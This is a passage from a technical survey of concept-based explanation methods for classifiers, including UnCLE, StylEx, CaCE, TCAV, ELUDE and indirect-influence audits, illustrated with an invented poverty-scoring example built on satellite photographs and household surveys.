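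The user study favours UnCLE for similar reasons. Eighteen graduate students saw a photograph, the prediction and an explanation, and then predicted what the model would do with five altered versions. When they had to recognise versions that keep the class, their "yes" answers were right 72.0% of the time with UnCLE's rules and 63.9% with attributions from Explain Any Concept. When they had to recognise versions that change the class, the figures were 97.0% and 82.8%. But the altered versions were made with the same kind of concept-level editing, and a rule of the form "if this stays, the class stays" nearly gives participants the answer. Liu and colleagues also kept only participants who followed a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation in a screening test. That is reasonable for testing whether people can apply an explanation, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a bad one.

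UnCLE took about 12 seconds per photograph with LIME, compared with 2 for LIME alone. With a short time limit it did worse than the older methods, but overtook them as the limit increased.

ConceptLIME (2024) had already brought concepts into LIME. Its successor, SCLIME (Stable Concept-based LIME), also changes the sampling. As *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) describes it, SCLIME extracts concepts without an annotated dataset, then creates samples near the original by *rejection sampling*, which draws candidates at random and discards those that fail a condition. The paper reports that SCLIME has better fidelity and stability than LIME, and argues that ConceptLIME solved only part of the problem. UnCLE's comparison includes ConceptLIME but not SCLIME, so the published scores don't show whether UnCLE or SCLIME is better.

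### Edits that come in degrees

Many image generators build a picture from a list of numbers called a *latent code*. Changing one of these numbers changes the picture gradually, and sometimes the change is one that people recognise, such as a skin lesion becoming slightly rounder or a face slightly older. A concept can therefore vary by degree instead of being only on or off.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, use this to find what an image would need in addition for the classifier to put it in another class. They give each attribute a function aᵢ whose value rises as the attribute becomes more pronounced. In simplified form, their method searches for an image x′ that minimises

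γ · Σᵢ max(aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′), 0) + β · Σᵢ |aᵢ(x′)| − c · min(m(x′), κ) + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises any attribute that falls below its original value, so that the edit only adds attributes. The second keeps the number of additions small. In the third, m(x′) is the margin by which another class outscores the original one, and κ is the margin beyond which increasing it further brings no benefit. The last term keeps x′ close to x in both pixels and latent code. The explanation is the list of attributes whose values rose.

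Luss and colleagues trained a generator on photographs of skin lesions that had no annotated attributes. They made its latent variables vary as independently as possible and picked ten that seemed to control size, roundness, darkness and the border. The classifier called one lesion a melanoma, but would have called it a harmless mole if it had been rounder. It called another benign, but would have called it a melanoma if it had been darker. A super-pixel explanation can't express either reason, because the whole lesion is already present.

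For portraits, Luss and colleagues used 11 attributes, such as bangs, makeup and an oval face, and trained a separate classifier to recognise each. Some of these classifiers were inaccurate. The one for "oval face" was right on only 63.7% of test images, although the attribute appears in several of the published explanations. The rule against removing things also failed in one example, where the edit that changed the prediction from woman to man removed the woman's bangs. They explain that their penalty discourages removals but doesn't forbid them.

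They also surveyed 200 people, who rated these explanations as slightly more useful than those from LIME and the heatmap method Grad-CAM. The advantage came mostly from the text that lists the additions. The survey measured how helpful people found the explanations, not whether the explanations let them predict the classifier's behaviour.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) removes the need to choose attributes in advance. Its method, StylEx, trains a generator to explain an existing classifier. During training, the generator receives the classifier's output for each image and incurs a penalty if the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original. This pushes the generator to reproduce details that affect the classifier's output.

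StylEx then searches the numbers that control the generator's style. It shifts each number up and down in many images and records the average change in the classifier's score for the target class. It selects the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose scores changed enough, and repeats the search on the rest. A person looks at the edited images and names each selected number.

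Up to ten of these changes together reversed the classifier's decision in the following share of 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 100% |

The last row shows how much an explanation can depend on the generator. Without the special training, the generator drew only healthy retinas, so none of its edits could reveal a sign of disease. An analyst who trusted it would have concluded that the classifier ignores every attribute. For cats and dogs, ten changes were too few. Reversing 94% of the decisions took 40, which is a long list for a reader.

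Participants matched edits of the same attribute correctly 92% to 98% of the time, and everyone who described the top attribute for perceived age used the word "glasses". This is evidence that each edit has a consistent visible effect, but the classifier may react to something else in the same edit that people don't notice.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) presents a method that separates the latent factors that affect the classifier's decision from those that don't, without requiring each factor to match one meaningful feature. This may suit an analyst who wants to see what kind of change affects the decision, but a factor that mixes several properties is harder to report as an attribute with a number.

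### The causal concept effect

Any method that assigns a number to a concept has to separate the effect of the concept from the effects of things that usually accompany it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the number they want as

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(X) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = 0) ]

The notation do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1 and leaves the other concepts unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. If most photographs of bicycles also contain cars, that comparison would give cars a large effect on the output "bicycle", even if removing the cars never changed the output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) names this as the advantage over TCAV, which uses concept directions in the model's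 internal states and captures only an association.

The definition also works for concepts with more than two values if the analyst compares the values in pairs. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits and treated colour as a single concept with 13 possible values.

To estimate the effect, they trained a generator that receives the concept and the class label as separate inputs. For one estimate, they compared pairs of entirely generated images that differed only in the concept input. For the other, they started from a real image, inferred its latent code, and generated a version with the concept reversed. On three datasets, they could also intervene on the concept directly and measure the true effect. On one of these, the coloured digits, both estimates came within 0.005 of the true effect. The table below covers the other two. Each image in the bars dataset shows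 a single bar, whose direction is the class and whose colour is the concept. The rooms dataset contains photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real images | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
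| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The generated pairs come close to the true effect in every row, while the simple comparison always overstates it. But generated pairs only give an average over many invented images. Explaining the prediction for a particular photograph requires editing that photograph, and the estimate from such edits was about half the true effect in both rows with the strongest bias. For the bars with shares of 99% and 50%, it missed almost the whole effect. One possible reason is that the inferred latent code still contains some information about the colour, so reversing the concept input changes the picture too little.

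### Edits that change more than one thing

Generators learn from data in which properties occur together, so editing one property may change others too. If it does, the attribution reflects the generator's learned associations as well as the behaviour of the model being explained.

Suppose the ministry's model returns a poverty score of 0.7 for villages with thatched roofs and 0.2 for villages with metal roofs, and ignores roads. The analyst uses a generator to remove the paved road from a photograph of a village with metal roofs. In the generator's training data, villages without paved roads usually had thatch, so it also changes the roofs to thatch in 40% of its edits. The average score without the road is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. The score with the road is 0.2, so the road gets an attribution of −0.2 even though the model ignores roads.

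For a model that simply adds up its attributes with weights wₖ, the measured effect of attribute j is

wⱼ + Σₖ wₖrₖ

where the sum runs over the other attributes and rₖ is the average difference in attribute k between the versions with and without j. A perfect edit makes every rₖ zero. In the village, the weight of metal roofs is −0.5 and r is 0.4, which gives the −0.2.

Measuring fidelity can't reveal this error. If the generator changed the roofs every time it changed the road, a surrogate that used only the road would reproduce every output exactly. Choosing what to edit resembles choosing between conditional and marginal averages in SHAP. Changing the road along with whatever usually accompanies it produces believable villages but attributes the roofs' effect to the road, while changing the road alone avoids this but may produce a village unlike any in the training data. Mutually exclusive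 concepts, such as roof materials, can't be changed one at a time even in principle, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

Goyal and colleagues admit that their generator has this weakness and might draw a car whenever they ask for a bicycle. They expect it to reduce the confusion between concepts but not remove it. They propose two checks. The first uses the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second adds a meaningless concept, assigned to images at random, which should have no effect. Its estimated effect was 0.003.

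They also note that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. The second check is especially weak against entangled edits, because a random concept isn't correlated with anything, so the generator has no association to reproduce. A better test, which few real datasets allow, uses a concept that is correlated with the class but that the model is known to ignore. The first row of bars is such a case, and its estimates of 0.02 and 0.00 are more reassuring than the 0.003.

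Comparing generators is more practical. On portraits, where the true effect was unknown, Goyal and colleagues also changed hair colour with a different generator, StarGAN. With the strongest bias in the training data, StarGAN's edits gave an effect of 0.52, compared with 0.51 from their own edits of real images and 0.75 from the simple comparison. This agreement makes a fault specific to one generator less likely, but two generators trained on similar faces can share the same associations. Liu and colleagues also suggest using several generators to reduce bias, and found that UnCLE's fidelity hardly depends on which one they use. When they added a concept to the film-review list that was correlated with another, fidelity fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. As the village example shows, fidelity can be stable even when the effect is attributed to the wrong concept.

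The most direct test would be to check each edited image for unrequested changes. If "metal roof" is on the list of concepts, a detector can find images where the roof changed by mistake, and the analyst can discard them. This works only for listed properties and requires a reliable detector.

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable such detectors are. The method changes regions of an image, records how much the response for each concept shifts, weights the samples by closeness, and fits a surrogate made of boosted decision trees. This shows, for instance, whether the response for "blood vessels" depends on the parts of a retinal image that contain vessels. The paper compares concepts from MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM's responses were tied more closely to the correct regions, and the surrogate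 predicted them well (R² = 0.85). The vision-language model was more faithful on vessels and more stable under some image faults.

The R² measures how well the trees predict a detector's responses, not how often the detector is right. Mollapour and colleagues list concept entanglement among the field's problems, but their method can't measure how much a generator mixes concepts because it changes regions instead of editing concepts. It is more useful for checking the detectors that methods such as UnCLE rely on, and might have raised doubts about the "oval face" classifier.

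### Attributes with no appearance

All of these methods assume that changing the attribute would change how the input looks or reads. This holds for a roof or a paved road, but not for a tap running dry every other week.

If the analyst asks an image generator for the village with an unreliable water supply, it will still return a picture. It might draw browner fields or poorer houses, and the ministry's score would probably rise. That rise would measure how the model responds to brown fields and poor houses, which only the generator has linked to the water supply. No detector could check the edit either, because a photograph doesn't show whether the water is running.

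Electricity is a more deceptive case because power lines are sometimes visible from above. An analyst can erase them and measure the change in the score, but that change shows only the effect of the visible lines. A household under the lines may have no connection, and another may get electricity from a solar panel too small to see. To use the survey answer itself, the analyst has to leave the photograph unchanged and relate the answer to the score in another way.

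## When the attributes are not computed from the input

LIME can't learn anything about the survey answers if the photograph stays unchanged. Its loss compares g(a′), the surrogate's output for changed attributes, with f(x′), the model's output for a changed input. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe x′ only as the input "corresponding" to a′. With super-pixels, the mapping function supplies x′, but no such function exists for "the household has electricity", because many photographs are compatible with a yes, many with a no, and some with both.

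If the analyst changes the answers but not the photograph, every sample has the same output, f(x). A surrogate with b = f(x) and all weights at zero then has zero loss, but it explains nothing, like the all-zero surrogate for the flu patient.

She could also vary the photograph and the answers independently. Al-Shedivat and colleagues sample this way in a proof about LIME, but the proof concerns their contextual explanation networks, which receive the attributes as a second input, so changing an answer changes the output even if the photograph stays the same. They show that LIME then recovers the weights the network used, provided that the samples stay close to the case. The ministry's model never receives the answers, so its scores are unrelated to them when they vary independently of the photograph, and with enough samples all the weights approach zero again.

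The analyst's remaining option is to use real households. She runs f on the photograph of every surveyed household and regresses the scores on the survey answers. To keep the result local, she can give more weight to households whose answers resemble those of the household whose score she wants to explain.

This calculation is sensible, but it differs from LIME in two ways. LIME can create as many samples as the analyst has time to run, whereas *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* reports 642 household clusters in the Ugandan dataset. "Local" also now means similar questionnaire answers rather than similar photographs. Two households with nearly identical answers may live in different settings, one in a city and the other in a remote village, where f responds to quite different things.

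### The best possible surrogate

The error of any surrogate fitted to recorded pairs has two parts:

E[(f(x) − g(a))²] = E[Var(f(x) | a)] + E[(E[f(x) | a] − g(a))²]

Var(f(x) | a) is the variance of the scores among households that gave the same answers. No surrogate can reduce it, because g returns one value for all of these households. The second part is zero if g returns their average score, E[f(x) | a]. This average is therefore the best possible surrogate, at least when squared error is the measure. The share of the variance that it leaves unexplained is

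E[Var(f(x) | a)] / Var(f(x))

The share is zero if the answers determine the score, and one if the average score is the same whatever the answers. It can also be above zero for derived attributes, such as a binned column that merges rows with different outputs. In that case, the analyst can go back to the raw input and choose finer attributes. With a survey, she would need to ask another question, and perhaps no question would capture what the model responds to.

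In principle, she can estimate the unexplained variance without fitting a model, by finding pairs of households with identical answers and taking half the average squared difference between their scores. But 65 yes/no questions have about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of answers, so few households will match on all of them. In practice she has to assume a simple form for g, such as a weighted sum. The error she measures then includes both the unexplained variance and any error from that assumption, so a poor fit alone doesn't show whether the answers lack the information or the weighted sum is too simple.

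### A radio that the model cannot see

In an invented country, half the households are urban. The ministry's model looks only at night light, and it gives urban households a poverty score of 0.2 and rural ones 0.8. A radio is owned by 80% of urban households and 20% of rural ones. The analyst has a single survey answer, whether the household owns a radio, so her best surrogate returns the average score for owners and for non-owners:

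| Household | Share of all households | Model's score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, radio | 40% | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Urban, no radio | 10% | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Rural, radio | 10% | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Rural, no radio | 40% | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The surrogate gives radio ownership a weight of 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, although the model cannot detect radios. The variance of the scores is 0.09 overall and 0.0576 within each of the two radio groups, so radio ownership leaves 64% of the variance unexplained. If only one of two urban neighbours owns a radio, the surrogate's scores for them differ by 0.36. The model gives both 0.2, and they might even be in the same photograph.

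If the analyst adds "urban" to the attributes, the best surrogate becomes 0.8 − 0.6 · urban. It fits every household exactly, and the radio's coefficient falls to zero.

These numbers answer different questions:

| Number | Question |
|---|---|
| −0.36 | How far apart are the average scores of households with and without a radio? |
| 0, after adding "urban" | How far apart are they among households in the same kind of area? |
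| 0, from the model itself | How much does the score change if a household gets a radio and the photograph stays the same? |
| 64% | How much of the variation in scores remains among households with the same radio answer? |

The first number can be enough for some purposes. If the ministry distributes aid according to the score, an official may want to know whether households with an unreliable water supply tend to score higher than others. The difference in averages is enough to tell, whichever inputs the model uses. But this difference depends on the population as well as the model. In a survey limited to towns, the radio's −0.36 would be zero even with the same model.

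The two zeros are different results. The radio's coefficient after adding "urban" is zero only because "urban" tracks night light perfectly here. If interviewers recorded the kind of area wrongly for a random 10% of households, the radio would get a coefficient of −0.17 and "urban" one of −0.40. The radio would again help predict the score, because it would provide some of the information about the area that the faulty record had lost.

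Adding more attributes can also hide an attribute's real effect on the score. Suppose that connecting a village to the grid makes it brighter at night and so lowers its score. If the survey also recorded brightness, electricity would get a coefficient of zero, since brightness already determines the score. But the ministry could still change the score by building a power line. To predict that change, it would have to know how power lines alter photographs, which neither regression measures.

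### The experiment with noisy attributes

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested what happens when an explanation has to use bad attributes. They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The baseline models were a convolutional network for the digits and an LSTM, which reads text word by word, for the reviews. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, which first reported the experiment, gives the models' normal error rates as 0.75% and 13.2%.

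LIME's attributes were the pixels of the digit, shrunk to 20 by 20, and the words of the review. These are derived from the input, but the noise that Al-Shedivat and colleagues added to them is not, so the noisy attributes resemble badly recorded survey answers. The baseline models still received the clean digit or review.

The noise was Gaussian. At the weakest setting, 10 decibels, the signal had ten times the power of the noise. At the strongest, the noise had 1,000 times the power of the signal for digits and 100 times for reviews. In a second test, Al-Shedivat and colleagues added no noise but kept only a random subset of the attributes, to imitate how subjectively people select features for an explanation.

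Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared LIME with contextual explanation networks, which use the clean input to choose linear weights and predict by applying these weights to the attributes. They measured how often each method's explanations gave the wrong class on test data. The networks got worse as the attributes became noisier and, in the second test, as the number of attributes fell. LIME's explanations matched the baseline almost perfectly in both tests, even when they were, as the researchers put it, "essentially using pure noise".

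They conclude from this that post-hoc explanations can overfit any decision boundary when the attributes are noisy or incomplete, so a valid model may get absurd explanations. By contrast, when a contextual explanation network predicts well, they take this as a sign that the attributes contain a meaningful signal.

### Two possible causes of the perfect match

The match is too good for a single linear rule. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* reports that a linear classifier trained on the clean, shrunken pixels gets 8% of the digits wrong, compared with 0.75% for the convolutional network. But LIME fits a new surrogate for every image. Presumably, Al-Shedivat and colleagues then applied each surrogate to the image it was fitted to explain. If so, the surrogates, unlike the network, were not tested on held-out digits.

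Interpreting the result requires knowing how LIME sampled the noisy attributes and which inputs it paired with them. The appendices of the published paper list the networks' settings, including the size of each penalty, but not the number of samples, kernel width or sampling rule for LIME. The workshop version's appendix contains only a promise of "a detailed description" of the set-up. The settings may be in the code, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues said they would release.

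LIME may have changed the attributes without changing the input. Each surrogate would then return f(x), and LIME's error would equal the baseline's at every noise level and for every subset of attributes. This agrees with the reported result, but all the weights would be zero. Such an explanation is useless but not absurd, because it correctly shows that changing the noisy attributes has no effect on the model.

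The other possibility is the one that Al-Shedivat and colleagues have in mind, that LIME fitted the noise. An ordinary regression on k attributes of pure noise and n samples has an expected R² of

k / (n − 1)

on the samples used for the fit. Once the regression has subtracted the average, the outputs can vary in n − 1 independent directions. The k attributes cover k of these by chance, and on average they pick up that proportion of the variance. With 20 noise attributes and 50 samples, the expected R² is 20/49, or 0.41. When k reaches n − 1, the surrogate fits every sample exactly.

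How much of this could have happened in the experiment depends on numbers that are missing or inconsistent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples when they report how long LIME takes to run. With that many, the expected R² would be:

| Attributes | k | Expected R² on pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken pixels | 400 | 0.08 |
| Words, according to the main text of a later revision | 2,000 | 0.40 |
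| Words, according to the published appendix | 5,000 or 20,000 | 1 |

Overfitting on this scale could explain the result for the reviews but not for the digits, unless LIME used far fewer samples or a kernel so narrow that only a few samples had much weight. LIME's usual limit on explanation length would also have prevented most of this overfitting. Even if LIME picked the ten best-fitting words out of 20,000 noise attributes, the R² with 5,000 samples would be only about 0.03.

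Al-Shedivat and colleagues don't show any of LIME's weights for the noisy attributes, so we can't tell whether those weights were near zero or large and random. Only large random weights would support the claim about absurd explanations.

The comparison with contextual explanation networks is also uneven, because these networks had to predict the true label from the noisy attributes, while LIME only had to match the baseline's output on cases it had already used. If the attributes are pure noise, E[f(x) | a] is the same for every case and the unexplained share is 1, so a surrogate tested on new cases would have got worse too. The experiment is good evidence against judging an explanation by how well it fits its own samples, but weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation in general.

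Poor accuracy isn't a guaranteed warning for the networks either. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that their network may learn to ignore the attributes if the raw input already predicts the label well, and they propose an extra training term to discourage this.

### Testing the surrogate on new households

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring a surrogate's fidelity on the samples used to fit it. With super-pixels, this usually does little harm. A surrogate fitted to pure noise with 60 regions and 1,000 masks would have an R² of about 0.06, and the analyst can always draw more masks. With a survey, she can't add households, and the more local the explanation, the fewer she has to fit it on.

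The table shows the expected R² for attributes of pure, normally distributed noise. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had 500 training clusters and 65 survey variables in Uganda, while the choice of 100 similar clusters is invented:

| Noise attributes | Households or clusters in the fit | R² on the same cases | R² on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.41 | −0.75 |
| 65 | 100 similar ones | 0.66 | −2.0 |
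| 65 | 500 | 0.13 | −0.15 |

All three surrogates do worse on new cases than one that always returns the average score, so testing them on households left out of the fit would make pure noise easy to detect.

Real survey answers contain some signal, but chance still inflates the fit. If 65 answers truly explained 36% of the variance, a regression on 100 clusters would appear to explain about 78%. The analyst can check this by shuffling the answers among the households and fitting the surrogate again. If the R² hardly falls, the original answers contributed little beyond chance. The shuffling check also works when LIME selects a few attributes first, a step the simple formula doesn't account for.

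The test works only if the held-out cases have different scores. If the analyst generates new samples by changing the answers while keeping the same photograph, the constant surrogate predicts all of them perfectly. Classification accuracy isn't enough either, since a surrogate that always returns the most common class can often be right.

Held-out fidelity is less informative when attributes are missing. Leaving "urban" out of the radio example lowers fidelity from 1 to 0.36, which shows that the radio doesn't account for most of the variation. But the analyst doesn't learn what is missing, and the weight of −0.36 stays the same however many households she tests. Fidelity may also barely fall when the remaining attributes contain the same information. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are often similar, so a surrogate that still fits after losing half of them isn't necessarily overfitting.

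Held-out fidelity can rule out a chance pattern, but it can't show whether the model uses an attribute or the attribute is only correlated with something the model uses. With thousands of households, radio ownership explains 36% of the variance both in the sample and outside it. If every urban household owned a radio and no rural household did, radio ownership would explain 100% of the variance, with a weight of −0.6, even though it still wouldn't be an input to the model.

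To make that distinction, the analyst has to change the photograph. In the invented country, she could darken the lights of a town and watch the score rise from 0.2 to 0.8, so bright lights have an effect of −0.6 on the model. The survey and the photographs together show that 80% of radio owners live in brightly lit areas, compared with 20% of the others, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the radio's weight:

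−0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36

The −0.6 describes the model, and the 0.6 describes the country. This calculation works because the model uses only night light, and the analyst knows how to change it. If a model responded to roofs, roads and fields together, she would need to measure its response to each and to their interactions, and the result would omit anything she failed to identify in the photograph.

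## Explaining a finished model with annotated attributes

The ministry's analyst regressed the model's scores on survey answers because she couldn't change a photograph to match a different answer. Several published methods start in the same way, with attributes that people have labelled, either on the cases themselves or on a separate set of examples, and look for a connection between these labels and a model that is already trained.

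Annotators usually label attributes while looking at the picture or reading the text. The labels are recorded separately, but the input nearly determines them, since someone who marks "sky" can point to it in the photograph. A survey answer can describe something a photograph doesn't show, such as an unreliable water supply, so good results with annotated pictures may not carry over to survey answers.

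### Labels first, then a remainder

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides a classifier's behaviour into a part that labelled attributes can reproduce and a part that they can't. The method needs images with yes/no attribute labels, preferably from outside the classifier's training set. It also needs the classifier's *activations*, the numbers that its internal layers compute. v(x) denotes the activations in the last layer before the output.

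The first step runs f on every image and records the predicted class, ŷ. It then fits a linear surrogate that predicts ŷ from the labels a:

minimise over W: Σ loss(ŷ, Wa) + λ · |W|

The loss is high when the surrogate gives the recorded class a low probability. The second term is the lasso penalty, which pushes weak weights to zero. Unlike LIME, ELUDE fits one surrogate for all images.

The second step keeps W fixed and adds a term from the activations:

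minimise over U and V: Σ loss(ŷ, Wa + VUv(x))

U condenses the activations into r numbers, and V holds each number's weight for each class. The classifier's output is a linear function of v(x), so if ELUDE fitted both parts together, the fit could leave the labels unused.

A small r leaves less to inspect but reproduces less of the model. To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues find how many condensed numbers are needed to reproduce f without labels, then subtract the number of labels in use. In one test this gave r = 32 − 29 = 3, although the fit kept improving until r was about 8.

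They tried ELUDE on a network that recognises scenes, with its predictions sorted into 2, 16 or 365 classes, and on two networks that recognise 200 species of bird. The share explained is the percentage of held-out photographs for which the surrogate picks the same class as the network:

| Network | Labels alone | With unnamed features added |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | Not needed |
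| Scenes, 16 groups | 46.2% | Over 75% with 8 |
| Scenes, 365 classes | Lower still | Over 65% with 32, over 70% with 64 |
| Birds, network that predicts attributes first | 29.4% | Over 80% with 8 |
| Birds, ordinary network | 26.6% | Over 80% with 32 |

Six labels are enough to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. Sky, tree and building count towards outdoors, and floor, wall and ceiling count towards indoors. A linear fit on all the activations, which sets the upper limit, reached 97.7% for this split, so there was little left to explain. For the 16 groups, the upper limit was 78.0%.

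The labels reproduced 46.2% of the network's predictions overall, but the share varied widely between groups. They reproduced 99.0% of "home or hotel" predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven of the 16 groups. Homes and hotels are common in the test photographs, so a surrogate that always answered "home or hotel" would also have reproduced some of the network's predictions.

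The bird results are more surprising. The labels explain both networks about equally well, although one would expect them to explain one network far better because it predicts the labelled attributes as an intermediate step. The difference from the ordinary network is 2.8 percentage points, which could be chance with about 1,160 test photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the attribute-predicting network relies on graded attribute values, while the labels are only yes or no. If they are right, binary labels miss much of what the network does, even when they cover the right attributes.

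An older method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), also represents a prediction as a weighted sum of attributes plus a remainder. It allows only positive weights, and its remainder has many dimensions. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two methods on the 365 scene classes, using the same 660 attributes. For an indoor movie theatre, both list the silver screen, the stage and the seats.

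They conclude that the important attributes tend to agree, but this seems to overstate the agreement. They print the top six attributes for six randomly chosen scenes, and the lists share only 8 of 36 entries. The two lists for "embassy" share none. Some of the disagreement is expected, because ELUDE also lists attributes that count against a scene. The comparison can't show which list is closer to the network's reasons, because nobody knows what those reasons are.

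With ELUDE, an attribute can also appear to explain much of a model that does not use it. In the invented country where the model uses only night light, suppose it classifies a household as poor if the score is above 0.5. With radio ownership as the only label, ELUDE's first step would predict "not poor" for owners and "poor" for everyone else, which matches the model for 80% of households. The second step would add night light and match the model for all of them. The analyst would report that radio ownership explains 80% of the model and one unnamed feature explains the rest, although night light explains everything. This happens because ELUDE fits the labels first, so whatever they share with the activations is attributed to them.

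### A direction for a concept

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) doesn't require labels on the images it explains. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues let the user define a concept with examples, such as photographs of striped objects. For one test, they collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The method also needs random pictures for comparison and access to the network's activations and gradients.

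TCAV runs both sets of pictures through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The *concept activation vector*, d, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. TCAV then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ s(v(x) + εd) − s(v(x)) ] / ε = ∇s(v(x)) · d

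Here v(x) are the activations in the chosen layer, and s is the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. With two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations towards the concept raises the score. TCAV doesn't have to search for a mapping function, because it changes the activations and never has to produce a changed photograph.

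The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If stripes have a TCAV score of 0.9 for "zebra", moving towards stripes raises the model's zebra score in 90% of zebra photographs. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so these increases could be large or almost zero.

The method depends on the concept being *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. The activations contain only information from x, so if households with and without a radio had identical photographs, their activations would be identical and no classifier could separate them. Training would still return a vector, as it does even for two random sets of pictures, but its direction would be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly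 from 0.5.

They also check how well the classifiers do on held-out pictures. Colours were easy to decode in every layer of the network, while objects and people became easier in later layers, so the classifier for a concept can fail in one layer and work in another.

Decodability is necessary, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept. In the invented country, a classifier can predict radio ownership from night light with 80% accuracy, but the direction it finds represents only brightness. Moving in that direction lowers the poverty score of every household, provided the model responds smoothly to light, so radios get a TCAV score of 0 for "poor". This result is consistent and would pass the significance test. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO". The top three were pinstripes,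 probably because the example photographs showed people in suits.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from a test with a partly known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy. TCAV scores closely matched these results. All four networks used mainly the image for cabs, and for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions used the image more. Fifty people who saw heatmaps rather than TCAV scores correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The test is encouraging, but captions and pictures are unusually easy to separate.

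### Auditing for attributes the model never receives

A lender can remove race from its data and still discriminate through postcodes, if people of different races live in different areas. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, call this *indirect influence*. Their audit needs a table of records that includes the attribute, and it runs f on altered records without using the model's internals.

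The idea is to change the other columns as little as possible until they no longer reveal the attribute. The influence of the attribute is then

accuracy of f on the original records − accuracy of f on the altered records

The auditor can also replace the true outcomes with the model's original predictions. The difference is then the share of predictions that change, which is closer to what an explanation needs.

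For a yes/no attribute and a numerical column, the audit keeps each record's rank within its group and moves its value to the midpoint between the two groups' values at that rank. If the median brightness is 60 among households with electricity and 20 among those without, both medians become 40. Brightness then has the same distribution in both groups, but households that were bright for their group remain so. Adler and colleagues alter one column at a time, so combinations of columns may still reveal the attribute. They also divide a numerical attribute into bins before removing it, which again loses the variation within each bin.

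Adler and colleagues tested the audit on a decision tree that used only column A, in a table where column B was twice A and column C was minus A. A method that measures direct use gave B and C no importance. In the audit, the tree's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the information in A was removed, and to 53% when the information in B or C was removed. Ranking the three columns almost equally is correct here, because the audit measures how much the decisions depend on information that an attribute shares with other columns.

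It would also assign the radio an influence. Night light is bright for 80% of owners and 20% of the others. Making it bright for 50% of each group changes the light, and therefore the model's prediction, for 30% of households. Like the radio's regression weight of −0.36, this influence doesn't mean that the model detects radios.

Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, extend the audit to images and to single cases. They train three networks on inputs for which the attribute is known. An encoder compresses the input into a short code. A decoder receives the code and the attribute and rebuilds the input. An adversary tries to guess the attribute from the code alone, and the encoder's training minimises

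error of the rebuilt input − β · error of the adversary's guess

where β sets how strongly the encoder must hide the attribute. If this works, everything related to the attribute has to reach the decoder through the attribute itself. The auditor can then change it, let the decoder build a new input, run f on that, and compute a SHAP value.

The decoder is thus a learned mapping function for a recorded attribute. The ministry's analyst had no such function. The decoder has the same weakness as other generators. If it were trained with radio ownership, it would probably learn to brighten the lights for owners.

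Marx and colleagues tried the method on small pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. The classifier recognised hearts with 97% accuracy. The dataset recorded each shape's type, size, orientation and position, but the classifier didn't receive these as inputs. The audit correctly gave the type the most influence and the other attributes almost none, but even the type's influence came out small. Marx and colleagues suggest that the classifier was sensitive to errors in the rebuilt pictures, which could have made the results unstable.

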